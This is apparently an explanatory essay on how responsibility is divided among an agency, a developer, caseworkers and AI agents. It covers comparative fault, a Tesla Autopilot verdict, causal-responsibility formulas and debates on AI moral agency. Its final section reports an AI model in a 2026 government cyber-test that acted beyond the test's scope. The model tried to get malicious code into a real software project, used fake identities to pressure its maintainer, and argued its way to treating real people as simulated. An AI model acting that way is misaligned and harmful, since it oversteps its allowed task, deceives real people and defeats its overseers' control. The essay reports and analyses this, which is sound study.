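Others at the agency and the developer are less closely connected. An engineer who has never heard of the agency is probably to blame for, at most, her own contribution. A manager who urged the caseworkers to hurry has influenced them, so some of their approvals fall within his scope. Collins and de Haan also count influence that someone could reasonably have used but didn't, so the scope of a manager who knew about the Friday arrangement and let it continue would include approvals too. They note that many large corporations try to keep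 junior employees ignorant of the harm they do, which also keeps those employees' scope small.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz defends the broader view that anyone who intentionally takes part in a collective wrong is accountable for all of it. Collins and de Haan reply with an example of three siblings who want to protect the youngest in the family from a bully. Two of them tell the bully off, but the eldest beats him up, which the others neither knew about nor expected. On Kutz's view, all three are accountable for the same things, including the beating, although they may be to blame to different degrees. Collins and de Haan think this makes the two who only talked answerable for too much.

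Blame can be small in scope but high in degree, as it can be for someone who plays a minor part in a genocide. But Collins and de Haan don't treat scope and degree as entirely independent. They imagine Willy, who goes along with whatever his group does, and think he must be more to blame for joining in a genocide than for joining in the theft of a wallet. They propose that the size of the group's harm sets a range of possible degrees of blame, and that facts about Willy's own agency determine where he falls within it. Luck therefore affects the range, since Willy doesn't choose what his group will do. Anyone who thinks blame should depend only on what a person controls will probably find that hard to accept.

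### Why legal shares add up to 100%

Courts often divide responsibility into percentages. They can do this without committing the pie fallacy, because they have to divide a fixed amount of compensation. If losing the home cost the family $100,000, that sum compensates them in full, however many parties were responsible and however responsible each one was. Each dollar one party pays therefore reduces the amount left for the others to pay.

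Under comparative fault, a judge or jury gives each party, including an injured person who was partly at fault, a percentage of the fault and uses the percentages to decide who pays what. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the whole loss from any one of the liable parties, who can then try to recover the others' shares from them. A legal system can combine the two rules, and the difference between them matters most when a liable party can't pay.

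Suppose a jury awards the family $100,000 and finds the agency 60% at fault, the developer 30% and the caseworker 10%, but the developer is bankrupt. If each party owes only its own percentage, the family collects $70,000. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect all $100,000 from the agency, which might recover $10,000 from the caseworker but nothing from the developer.

| | Share of fault | Each pays only its share | Joint and several liability |
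|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 60% | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Developer (bankrupt) | 30% | $0 | $0 |
| Caseworker | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Loss left with the family | | $30,000 | $0 |

Under joint and several liability, the developer's bankruptcy costs the agency $30,000, although it changes nothing about what the agency did. The rule can be even harsher on the caseworker, because the family could collect the full $100,000 from her. The argument for the rule is that somebody has to bear the missing $30,000, and the family did nothing wrong.

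Kaiserman proposes that defendants should pay only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. On this view, whether responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided seems to depend on how the loss was caused. If two wrongs jointly caused it, each wrongdoer would owe part of it. If either wrong was enough on its own, each contributed fully, so each would owe the whole, even though the victim needs the money only once. This result looks much like joint and several liability.

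Florida has moved from joint and several liability toward liability by percentage share. Rumberger's *Potential Exposure Under Florida's Evolving Joint and Several Liability Landscape* dates the change to a 1987 law that introduced percentage shares but kept joint and several liability for some economic losses. A 2006 bill largely abolished what remained of joint and several liability, according to a Florida Senate analysis (2006).

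### The Tesla verdict

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided fault for a fatal crash between Tesla and George McGee, a driver who was supposed to be supervising the company's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. Claims Journal (2026) reports that he went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

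The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Florida law allows a defendant to argue that someone outside the lawsuit bears some or all of the fault (Florida Senate, *2025 Florida Statutes*, 2025).

The jury put the victims' total losses at $129 million, and Tesla's 33% share came to $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Under traditional joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have pursued Tesla for the whole $129 million, less what McGee had paid. When each defendant owes only a percentage share, the size of one defendant's settlement usually doesn't affect what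 another owes, according to HPY Law's *How Settlement Credits Work* (2019).

McGee was both operator and reviewer, in the terms used for the benefits agency. But Autopilot acts unless the driver intervenes, whereas a payment stops only after the caseworker approves. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads and done more to keep them attentive. In a motion filed after the verdict, Tesla (2025) called the crash "entirely the doing" of a reckless driver. It said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, overriding the cruise control, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

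Under individualism, if Tesla's design really made no difference to the crash, then Tesla did not contribute to it, whatever one thinks of McGee. But McGee's recklessness doesn't by itself clear Tesla, any more than one assassin's guilt clears the other. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention, but the crash could also have depended on a defect in the car.

The percentages also measure Tesla's fault only relative to McGee's. The jury thought McGee was about twice as much at fault as Tesla, which could be true whether both were slightly or grossly at fault. If McGee had also been drunk, his percentage would presumably have gone up and Tesla's down, even though Tesla would have sold him the same car.

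Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that filed a brief supporting Tesla, argues that punitive damages are unavailable in such a case when a third party bears primary responsibility for the injury. As a claim about what Tesla deserves, this comes close to the pie fallacy, since how badly Tesla behaved doesn't depend on how badly McGee behaved. The group makes a better point that the plaintiffs relied only on strict liability, which doesn't require proof that the manufacturer was at fault, and that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. The 33% is therefore poor evidence of how much moral blame Tesla deserves.

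The percentages may still affect the amount of punitive damages. Tesla argues that Florida caps these at three times the compensation the company has to pay, or about $128 million. If the cap were based on the victims' full losses, it would be $387 million, and the $200 million award would fall below it.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

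The victims in this case were bystanders, but most people who have died in crashes involving Autopilot were driving the car. Marquette University Law School points out that in most states, a driver with the same share of fault as McGee would collect nothing from Tesla. Tesla could be 33% at fault in both cases and owe $42.57 million in the bystanders' case but nothing in the driver's.

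## Calculating each party's contribution to an outcome

Juries assign percentages of fault by judgment, without a formula. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have proposed formulas for how much each party contributed to an outcome. All of these formulas need a model of what would have happened if someone had acted differently. This is usually a structural causal model, a list of variables with equations showing how some depend on others.

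Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains these models with a forest fire. Three variables represent whether lightning struck, whether an arsonist dropped a match and whether the forest burned. Each is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, the fire's value is the larger of the other two. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the fire's value is the smaller. To find out what would have happened without the match, we set the match to 0, leave the other equations alone and recalculate. If lightning also struck, the dry forest would still have burned without the match, but the wet one wouldn't have.

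### How close an act came to being decisive

The simplest test of whether an act caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test fails when there are more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no voter could have changed the result alone, so by this test nobody's vote caused it. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore count a vote as a cause if the result would have depended on it after some changes to the other votes. A vote's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed, or 0 if the vote isn't a cause. After an 11–0 win, five other voters have to switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those six voters has a degree of 1.

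This degree measures causal responsibility, and it doesn't divide up a fixed amount, since the six voters have six whole units between them. The Shapley value does divide a fixed amount. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way for partners to split what they gain by working together. To calculate it, we add the parties' acts one at a time, in every possible order, and note whose act completes the outcome. A party's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which its act does so. If the acts only change the probability of the outcome, it is the average change that the party's act makes. With n parties, the formula for party i is:

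Shapley value of i = the sum, over every set S of other parties, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the probability of the outcome if only the parties in S act, and |S| is the number of parties in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parties in S come before i. The Banzhaf index replaces that bracket with 1/2^(n−1), so every set of other parties counts equally.

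Suppose that the developer's release of the model, the agency's decision to deploy it and the caseworker's approval were each necessary for the wrongful stop. This treats the AI agent's mistake as a fixed consequence of the first two acts. Changing any one of the three acts would have kept the family's payments going, so each has a Chockler–Halpern degree of 1. If the acts are added one at a time, the stop happens only when the last one is added. Each act comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. For the Banzhaf index, there are four possible combinations of the other two acts, and an act changes the outcome only when both others are present, so each gets 1/4.

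Now suppose that release and deployment are given, that the AI agent's proposal is carried out if either of two caseworkers approves it, and that both approve a wrong proposal. The stop depended on the proposal, which has a degree of 1. It would have depended on each caseworker's approval only if the other had rejected the proposal, which is one change, so each caseworker has a degree of 1/2. In the Shapley calculation, the proposal completes the outcome in the four of six orders where at least one approval comes before it. Each approval completes the outcome only in the order where the proposal comes first and that approval comes second. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Adding the proposal changes the outcome for three of the four possible sets of approvals, and adding an approval changes it only when the proposal is present without the other approval, so the Banzhaf values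 are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

| | Chockler–Halpern degree | Shapley value | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: release, deployment and approval, each | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Case 1: total | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Case 2: the AI agent's proposal | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Case 2: each of the two approvals | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Case 2: total | 2 | 1 | 5/4 |

The Shapley values add up to one in both cases, which is convenient for splitting a bill. Reading them as shares of moral responsibility, however, would be the pie fallacy, the mistake of assuming that the parties divide a fixed amount of responsibility between them.

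The formulas also disagree about the two pairs of assassins. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each assassin 1/2 if either bullet was enough and 1 if both were needed, which reverses Kaiserman's ranking. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index give each assassin 1/2 in both cases. If a model includes only the two caseworkers' approvals, neither can distinguish an office that needs one approval from an office that needs two. So someone who hasn't decided what causal contribution is can't settle this by choosing a formula.

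### What the caseworker should have believed

Chockler and Halpern's second measure, the degree of blame, takes account of what a person believed. It is her expected degree of responsibility given her epistemic state, which consists of the situations she thought possible before she acted and the probability she gave each one. To calculate it, we work out her degree of responsibility in each situation and average the results, weighted by those probabilities. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullet had been wrongly certain that his rifle held a blank, his degree of responsibility would still be 1, but his degree of blame would be 0.

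If the caseworker is the only reviewer of a file and approves a wrong proposal, she wrongly stops a payment and her degree of responsibility is 1. If the proposal is right, her degree is 0 because no payment is wrongly stopped. If she believes that 2% of proposals are wrong, her degree of blame for approving is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. Suppose a memo in her inbox warned that the AI agent gets 10% of proposals wrong when an illness comes and goes, as this claimant's does. If she should have believed that figure, her degree of blame is 0.10. Both degrees of blame fall by half if a colleague's approval would also have been enough and she was sure he would approve.

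Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories use what a person believed beforehand, what she should have believed, or what she believes afterward. Once the family has proved that the proposal was wrong, using what the caseworker believes afterward gives a degree of blame of 1. One approval can therefore have a degree of blame of 0.02, 0.10 or 1, and the formula doesn't include a rule for choosing among them.

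That choice is a moral one, because the 10% describes a belief she never had. Using it amounts to claiming that she had a duty to read the memo and a fair chance to do so. If the memo arrived in the middle of a 300-file day, perhaps the agency should have made time for her to read it. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) give the example of someone who drives after several beers, believing that an accident is unlikely. They don't think the driver's own estimate should determine his blame, and their definition allows whatever probabilities seem appropriate.

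The degree of blame also depends on how we describe the outcome. If the agency knows the error rate but nothing about this particular family, its degree of blame for the loss of the family's payments is also 0.02. But if the caseworker approves everything and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in a day of 300 files is 1 − 0.98^300, or about 99.8%. None of these stops could have happened without the agency's decision to use the AI agent, so its degree of blame for there being at least one is 0.998. This seems the better figure for judging a policy that covers every file.

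Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure the degree of blameworthiness by how much an act raised the probability of the outcome compared with an alternative, and reduce it if the alternative required a greater sacrifice. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, we don't blame him much for letting Tom die. They multiply the difference in probability by (N − s)/N, where s is the extra sacrifice and N is a number larger than the sacrifice any of the acts requires. Suppose a proper check would have removed the caseworker's 2% risk but required an extra personal sacrifice of 5 on some scale. If N is 10, her blameworthiness is 0.01, and if N is 100, it is 0.019. They accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective, so anyone who agrees with Nelkin that sacrifice reduces blame still has to decide by how much.

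This measure can give every member of a group a score of 0 for an outcome they could have prevented together. If either of two approvals is enough for a wrongful stop, and each caseworker is certain that the other will approve, neither approval raises the probability of the stop, so both caseworkers get 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed the problem in a case where many fishermen overfish, each expecting the others to do the same. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) calculates the group's blameworthiness first and divides it among the members using the Shapley value, which would give each caseworker half. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) adds a second test. Even if a person's act didn't change the probability of the outcome, she can be responsible if she could have made her own act less likely to be a cause of it, as each caseworker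 could have by rejecting the proposal. Beckers's solution seems closer to the ordinary view that "he would have approved it anyway" is a poor excuse.

### Blame over a series of decisions

AI agents often act in many steps, and the people who work with them respond along the way. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study teams whose members make a series of decisions toward a common goal. They divide blame for the gap between how well the team did and how well it could have done. Adapting a theorem from 1985, they prove that the Shapley value is the only method with all of these properties:

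- Efficiency: the members' blame adds up to the whole gap.
- Symmetry: members who contribute equally to the gap get equal blame.
- Contribution monotonicity: a member's blame depends only on what she adds to each possible group of the others, and never falls when those additions grow.

The Shapley value lacks two other properties that sound just as reasonable. One is rationality, which requires that no group get more blame than the improvement it could have made by itself. When either of two approvals was enough, neither caseworker could have saved the family by acting alone, yet the Shapley value gives each of them 1/6. This may be a reason to reject rationality rather than the Shapley value, since rationality would also clear both assassins of blame when either bullet was enough.

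The failure of performance monotonicity is more troubling. This property requires that a person's blame not increase if they do better while everyone else acts as before. Suppose the caseworker approves all 300 proposals unread and six are wrong. If she instead overruled the AI agent whenever something looked odd, she would catch five of the six errors but reject three correct proposals, leaving four mistakes. Suppose also that the only other possible improvement was for the developer to supply an AI agent that makes no mistakes.

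If she approves everything, improving her conduct first would remove two mistakes. Improving the AI agent first would remove all six and leave her nothing to improve. Her Shapley value is the average of 2 and 0, which is 1. If she overrules, she is already doing her best with this AI agent, so improving her conduct first removes no mistakes. But if we improve the AI agent first, her three mistaken rejections remain, and she could remove them by approving everything. Her Shapley value is then the average of 0 and 3, which is 1.5. Overruling therefore cuts the day's mistakes from six to four but raises her blame from 1 to 1.5.

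Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation where one agent steers across a grid and another can override it for a penalty. Some inaccurate estimates of the first agent's behavior brought the second agent less blame than an accurate one, so an overseer who wanted to minimise its blame would do better with a wrong estimate. They also proved that no method can combine efficiency, symmetry and performance monotonicity with invariance, which requires that a member who contributes nothing get no blame. Their own method, average participation, satisfies a weaker version of performance monotonicity but leaves some blame unassigned. The Banzhaf index can assign more blame than the whole gap.

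These results make it hard to defend the Shapley value as the one correct measure. Researchers also use the value to measure how much each piece of data contributes to the answer to a database query, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025) argues that Shapley's axioms don't establish a single valid measure there either.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies a case closer to the caseworker's. In a simulated intensive care unit, an AI system recommends one of eight treatments at each step, and a clinician can override it. In one case where treatment failed, overriding the AI system at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. Part of that effect would have come through the patient's condition and part through what the clinician and the AI system did next. The paper suggests that if the clinician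 could not be expected to predict the AI system's responses, she should get 73.5% of the blame for her action instead of all of it.

The simulation also varied how much the clinician trusted the AI system. The more she trusted it, the less of the effect passed through her own later actions, and none did if she never overrode it. This is a reasonable description of influence but would be a bad measure of blame, because a caseworker who approves everything adds nothing of her own after the AI agent makes a mistake, and that may be what she did wrong. The method also depends on causal assumptions that, as Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge, often fail in practice.

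A newer approach considers what each party could have prevented. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two self-driving cars that meet at a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%, leaving a 12% chance of a crash. Mu and Najib use the Shapley value to divide the other 88 percentage points, assigning 64 to the first car and 24 to the second. The first gets more because it was better able to stop. Similarly, the less likely the caseworker was to find an error in 96 seconds, the less responsible she would be for not looking. But a reviewer who had let her skills lapse would also be assigned less responsibility, unless the model included that earlier choice. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise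 moral responsibility.

### Choosing what goes into the model

Halpern says that there is no "right" choice of variables, though some are better than others. A model with no variable for smoking can't show that smoking caused someone's lung cancer. Under this approach, people who disagree about a cause end up debating which model describes the world better, which Halpern considers an advantage.

The first case above has no variable for the caseworker's workload. Suppose we add the agency's decision to set it at 300 files a day, and that this decision was also necessary for the wrongful stop. There are now four acts, each with a Shapley value of 1/4. The agency's two acts total 1/2, and the caseworker's value has fallen from 1/3 to 1/4, though the events themselves have not changed. Counting parties instead of acts returns her value to 1/3. But if three managers had to sign for the agency,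 and each signature was necessary, we could also count the managers separately, which would give her 1/5. Her Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility is 1 in every version.

That degree can also change with the model. Suppose either of two approvals is enough to stop the payment. The caseworker approves first, which stops it, and her colleague approves five minutes later. If the model records only the two approvals, each of them has a degree of 1/2. If it also records whose approval stopped the payment, the colleague's degree is 0. The caseworker's is then 1 if we may consider a situation in which she rejects the proposal and her colleague's approval doesn't work, or 1/2 if we rule that situation out as unrealistic.

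Each party's calculated contribution also depends on how a cause is defined. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, discuss a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is already there. Standard definitions count the antidote as a cause of the person's survival, though nobody would have poisoned the coffee without it. The paper proposes a definition that takes more account of how each agent's choices depend on earlier ones. In simulated card games, the largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility after correcting for such problems ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the formula.

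None of these formulas includes a person's duties. A technician who kept the payment system running that afternoon also did something necessary for the wrongful stop, and has the same Chockler–Halpern degree as the caseworker. But checking the file was her job, not the technician's. A supervisor who should have audited the files appears in the model only if we include a variable for an audit that never took place, and we usually include it because we already think someone should have done the audit. Beckers explicitly sets aside responsibility that comes from a role.

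Degree of blame also excludes intentions. Chockler and Halpern leave them out by design, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define them separately. Roughly, on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, a person intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her act not affected it. A caseworker who is only trying to clear her queue would have approved the proposal even if her approval had no effect on the family's income, while one who recognised the family's name and wanted to hurt them would not have. If both believed that 2% of proposals are wrong, both have a degree of blame of 0.02.

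## Whether an AI system can be morally responsible

When either of two approvals was enough to stop the payment, the AI agent's wrong proposal had a higher Shapley value than either approval. A scanner that dropped a page would get the same value if its error contributed to the outcome in the same way, but nobody thinks a scanner deserves blame. Whether the AI agent could deserve blame depends on three easily confused questions: whether it is an agent at all, whether it is a moral agent, and whether blaming it would have any effect.

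The first, agency, is the easiest. The philosopher Christian List counts something as an agent if it has goals and a picture of its surroundings, and acts on those surroundings to reach its goals given that picture. An AI agent that reads a file, checks it against the rules and drafts a letter seems to qualify, and so does a cat. A moral agent must also be able to recognise moral considerations and act on them, which a cat presumably can't. Strasser (2021) points out in *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions* that moral agency doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular act, since we sometimes excuse moral agents.

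### The argument that it cannot

Philosophers who deny that AI systems can be responsible mostly argue in the same way:

1. Something is morally responsible for what it does only if it has a certain feature.
2. AI systems lack that feature.
3. So AI systems are not morally responsible for what they do.

Arguments that AI systems cannot be morally responsible differ about which necessary feature these systems lack. The main candidates are consciousness, the capacity to be held to account, and values of one's own. Any one of these arguments would be enough if it were sound, so someone who thinks AI systems can be responsible has to answer all of them.

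Carissa Véliz defends the version about consciousness. She compares algorithms to "moral zombies", imaginary creatures that behave like moral agents but feel nothing. In her view, an agent must be able to feel to understand why harm matters. The caseworker has some idea what it would be like to lose her home. If the AI agent has never felt anything, Véliz thinks it can't understand what is bad about eviction, however much text about evictions it has processed, and so it can't be autonomous or accountable in the way morality requires.

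It isn't clear how much feeling moral responsibility requires. Someone born unable to feel physical pain can learn from other people that pain is bad and can be blamed for causing it. Véliz could answer that such a person has suffered in other ways and can reason from those experiences. The question is then whether understanding harm requires having suffered, or whether it is enough to predict harm, give it the right weight and avoid it.

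List disputes the first premise with a comparison to companies. We hold companies responsible, though hardly anyone thinks a company has a consciousness beyond that of its staff. We also can't always reduce a company's judgment to the judgments of its staff. Suppose the law allows the benefits agency to stop a payment only if the claimant has recovered and has received proper notice, and three officials vote on the case.

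| | Has the claimant recovered? | Was the notice proper? | Should the payment stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second official | Yes | No | No |
| Third official | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agency votes on each condition and then applies the law, it stops the payment, even though two of the three officials think it shouldn't. The decision belongs to the agency in a way that it doesn't belong to most of its members. List infers that an AI system could in principle be responsible too, if it could make moral judgments and had the relevant information and enough control over its actions.

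But every vote in the table came from a conscious person who could understand what an eviction is. The comparison shows that a group can be an agent without a consciousness of its own, but not that responsibility can exist where nobody involved in forming the judgment is conscious, which is what an argument for AI responsibility would need to establish.

The second premise, that AI systems are not conscious, is probably true of today's systems, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. Asking the systems doesn't help much, because they learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5 was unusually skeptical of its own self-reports and repeatedly asked the company to check them against evidence of its internal states.

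Robert Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons depends on whether they can be held to account. He argues that if a weapon that chooses its own targets commits a war crime, we can't hold the weapon responsible because we can't punish it. In his view, punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer, and destroying a machine wouldn't do that.

This is convincing about punishment but less so about responsibility in general, because the family that lost its home may want an explanation, or a change in how the agency works, more than it wants anyone to suffer. An AI agent can supply something that looks like the self-justification Gardner considered basic, but a justification produced afterward may have little to do with why the system acted.

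Blame also normally works through the blamed person's response to it. A caseworker who hears what happened to the family may feel terrible and read the next file differently. Many AI agents start each task from the same trained model with no memory of the last one. If someone tells such an agent on Friday that it ruined a family, the criticism won't affect its work on Monday unless someone includes it in the agent's instructions. The developer can retrain the model, but that is more like a repair, since it works whether or not the model accepts the criticism. An agent that remembered the criticism and changed because of it would be a better candidate for blame, so this objection applies to how people currently build and run AI agents and may not apply to all machines.

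One argument against holding an AI system responsible for acting on its values is that a developer chose what its training would reward. Humans don't choose their first values either, and we still blame adults for acting on values they got from their parents. But Alfred Mele's example of two philosophers suggests that how someone acquired their values still matters. Brainwashers secretly give an easygoing philosopher the values of her most industrious colleague. The two then have the same values, but the brainwashed one seems less responsible for acting on them. Training differs from brainwashing because it doesn't override values the model already had. It also differs from upbringing, because a grown child can come to reject what her parents taught her, while a deployed model usually can't change its own training. How much this second difference matters depends on whether owning a value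 requires being able to revise it.

None of the three versions is decisive, because each makes a claim about what responsibility requires that other philosophers reasonably reject.

### Asking for less

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004 that a system can be a moral agent without having a mind. They count a system as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil and it is interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside trigger) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes its state). Their example is a search-and-rescue dog, which is the source of a good deed even though the dog is playing a game and nobody thinks it morally responsible. They would call an AI agent accountable for harm in the same limited sense, and the fitting response is to monitor, modify, disconnect or delete it.

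This is coherent, but engineers already do all four to faulty software without calling it a moral agent. The Pusan study arguing that AI systems should share responsibility builds on this theory. According to EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility*, the study's author, the philosopher Hyungrae Noh, accepts that AI systems fail the traditional conditions. Noh proposes that humans and AI agents share a duty to deal with the harm AI causes, even when nobody intended or foresaw it. This duty is clear enough for humans but harder to interpret for AI agents. If an agent can recognise the duty and act on it, it already has much of what the traditional conditions require. If it can't, its "duty" is a design requirement that the developer has to meet.

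Strasser argues that when a human and a machine act together, the machine can bear part of the responsibility. She assumes a graded notion of moral agency that doesn't require consciousness. Adults bear more responsibility than children partly because they can foresee and control more. By that standard, a machine could sometimes bear more than the human working with it, since it processes more data and may act too fast for anyone to intervene. The AI agent, for example, can read the family's whole file in the time the caseworker takes to read a page or two. But adults also bear more because of their relationship to the child, even when the child has a skill they lack, and developers might stand in a similar relationship to their machines. Strasser's argument depends on her assumption about moral agency. Someone who denies that the AI agent is any kind of moral agent will say that its speed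 increases only its causal responsibility.

In the most radical proposal, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) set aside the question of what AI systems really are. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can assign, together or separately, to solve practical problems. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage when its owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies, without anyone having to believe that the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. A court could likewise seize the agent's funds or shut it down, if the agent had a stable identity, such as an entry in a register.

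This seems sensible as an account of liability. Leibo and colleagues also hold that moral personhood is a status that communities confer. A critic can reply that communities have denied that status to slaves and foreigners, and that they were wrong about what those people were as well as about what was useful. Selling the ship to compensate the victim also doesn't require anyone to think the ship deserved it.

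### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with several models, in 10 of which an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

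During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it had simply been mistaken, the epistemic condition might excuse it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for the institute by replaying the case with simulated tools. The model continues a long task from a summary of its earlier work, and the researchers added to this summary up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 statements. Yet when the researchers asked it about the attack separately, about four statements were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

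This looks like receptivity without reactivity, meaning that the model recognises the reason but doesn't act on it. Järviniemi and colleagues don't offer this philosophical interpretation, and three findings complicate it.

When the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. One extra section is a small change, so by Coates and Swenson's measure the model was quite reactive to a prohibition. The facts that made the prohibition reasonable had no visible effect. Similarly, a caseworker who ignored every sign that a claimant was still ill, but stopped when her manager told her to, would be responding to her manager rather than to the claimant's illness.

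Timing seems to have mattered too. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays from early points, the model began the attack in 83% of runs, but in only 13% once Anthropic had edited its earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. In replays from the middle of the attack or later, it stopped by itself in 2% of runs, and in 5% when the edited record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests a kind of "momentum" as the explanation. The early result is evidence of reactivity to a moral reason. But timing may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic placed the thought in the model's own reasoning, whereas the institute put facts in a summary.

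The last complication is that a model may recognise a reason through one process when answering a direct question and act through another. Fischer and Ravizza hold fixed the process that produced the act. Across the models in the institute's replays, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Perhaps Mythos 5 was often more like a caseworker who answers every question correctly in training but never thinks of the answers when she has a queue than like someone who sees that an act is wrong and does it anyway.

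When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued badly. It treated the maintainer's use of an AI coding assistant as a sign that no human was there, and sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, and every one they observed favored the conclusion that the target was simulated, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". In a person, ignorance of that kind would be a poor excuse, much like John's after he threw away the manual. The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish the task, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as indirect.

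The failure doesn't seem to be inherent in AI systems. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and when it didn't, it mainly cited practical obstacles. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, tried in 0.3% of runs, and mostly cited harm or the limits of the task when it held back. One would hope to see this restraint, and these reasons for it, in a moral agent. But newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so they may have been responding to that suspicion instead.

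### What the testers and the developer answer for

UK AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behavior. It had opened internet access, switched off the developers' safety filters, and built no system to monitor the runs live, and it hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, mistaken instructions also made the task look impossible within the rules, though the agent sometimes overstepped even when the instructions were correct. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits it was too slow to revisit that judgment. It had more control over the test than anyone else, but whether it could have foreseen the behavior is more debatable, since Anthropic published its first three similar incidents on July 30, two days after the institute's alarm. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*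 (2026) set the standard that the environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, which the July test had failed to meet.

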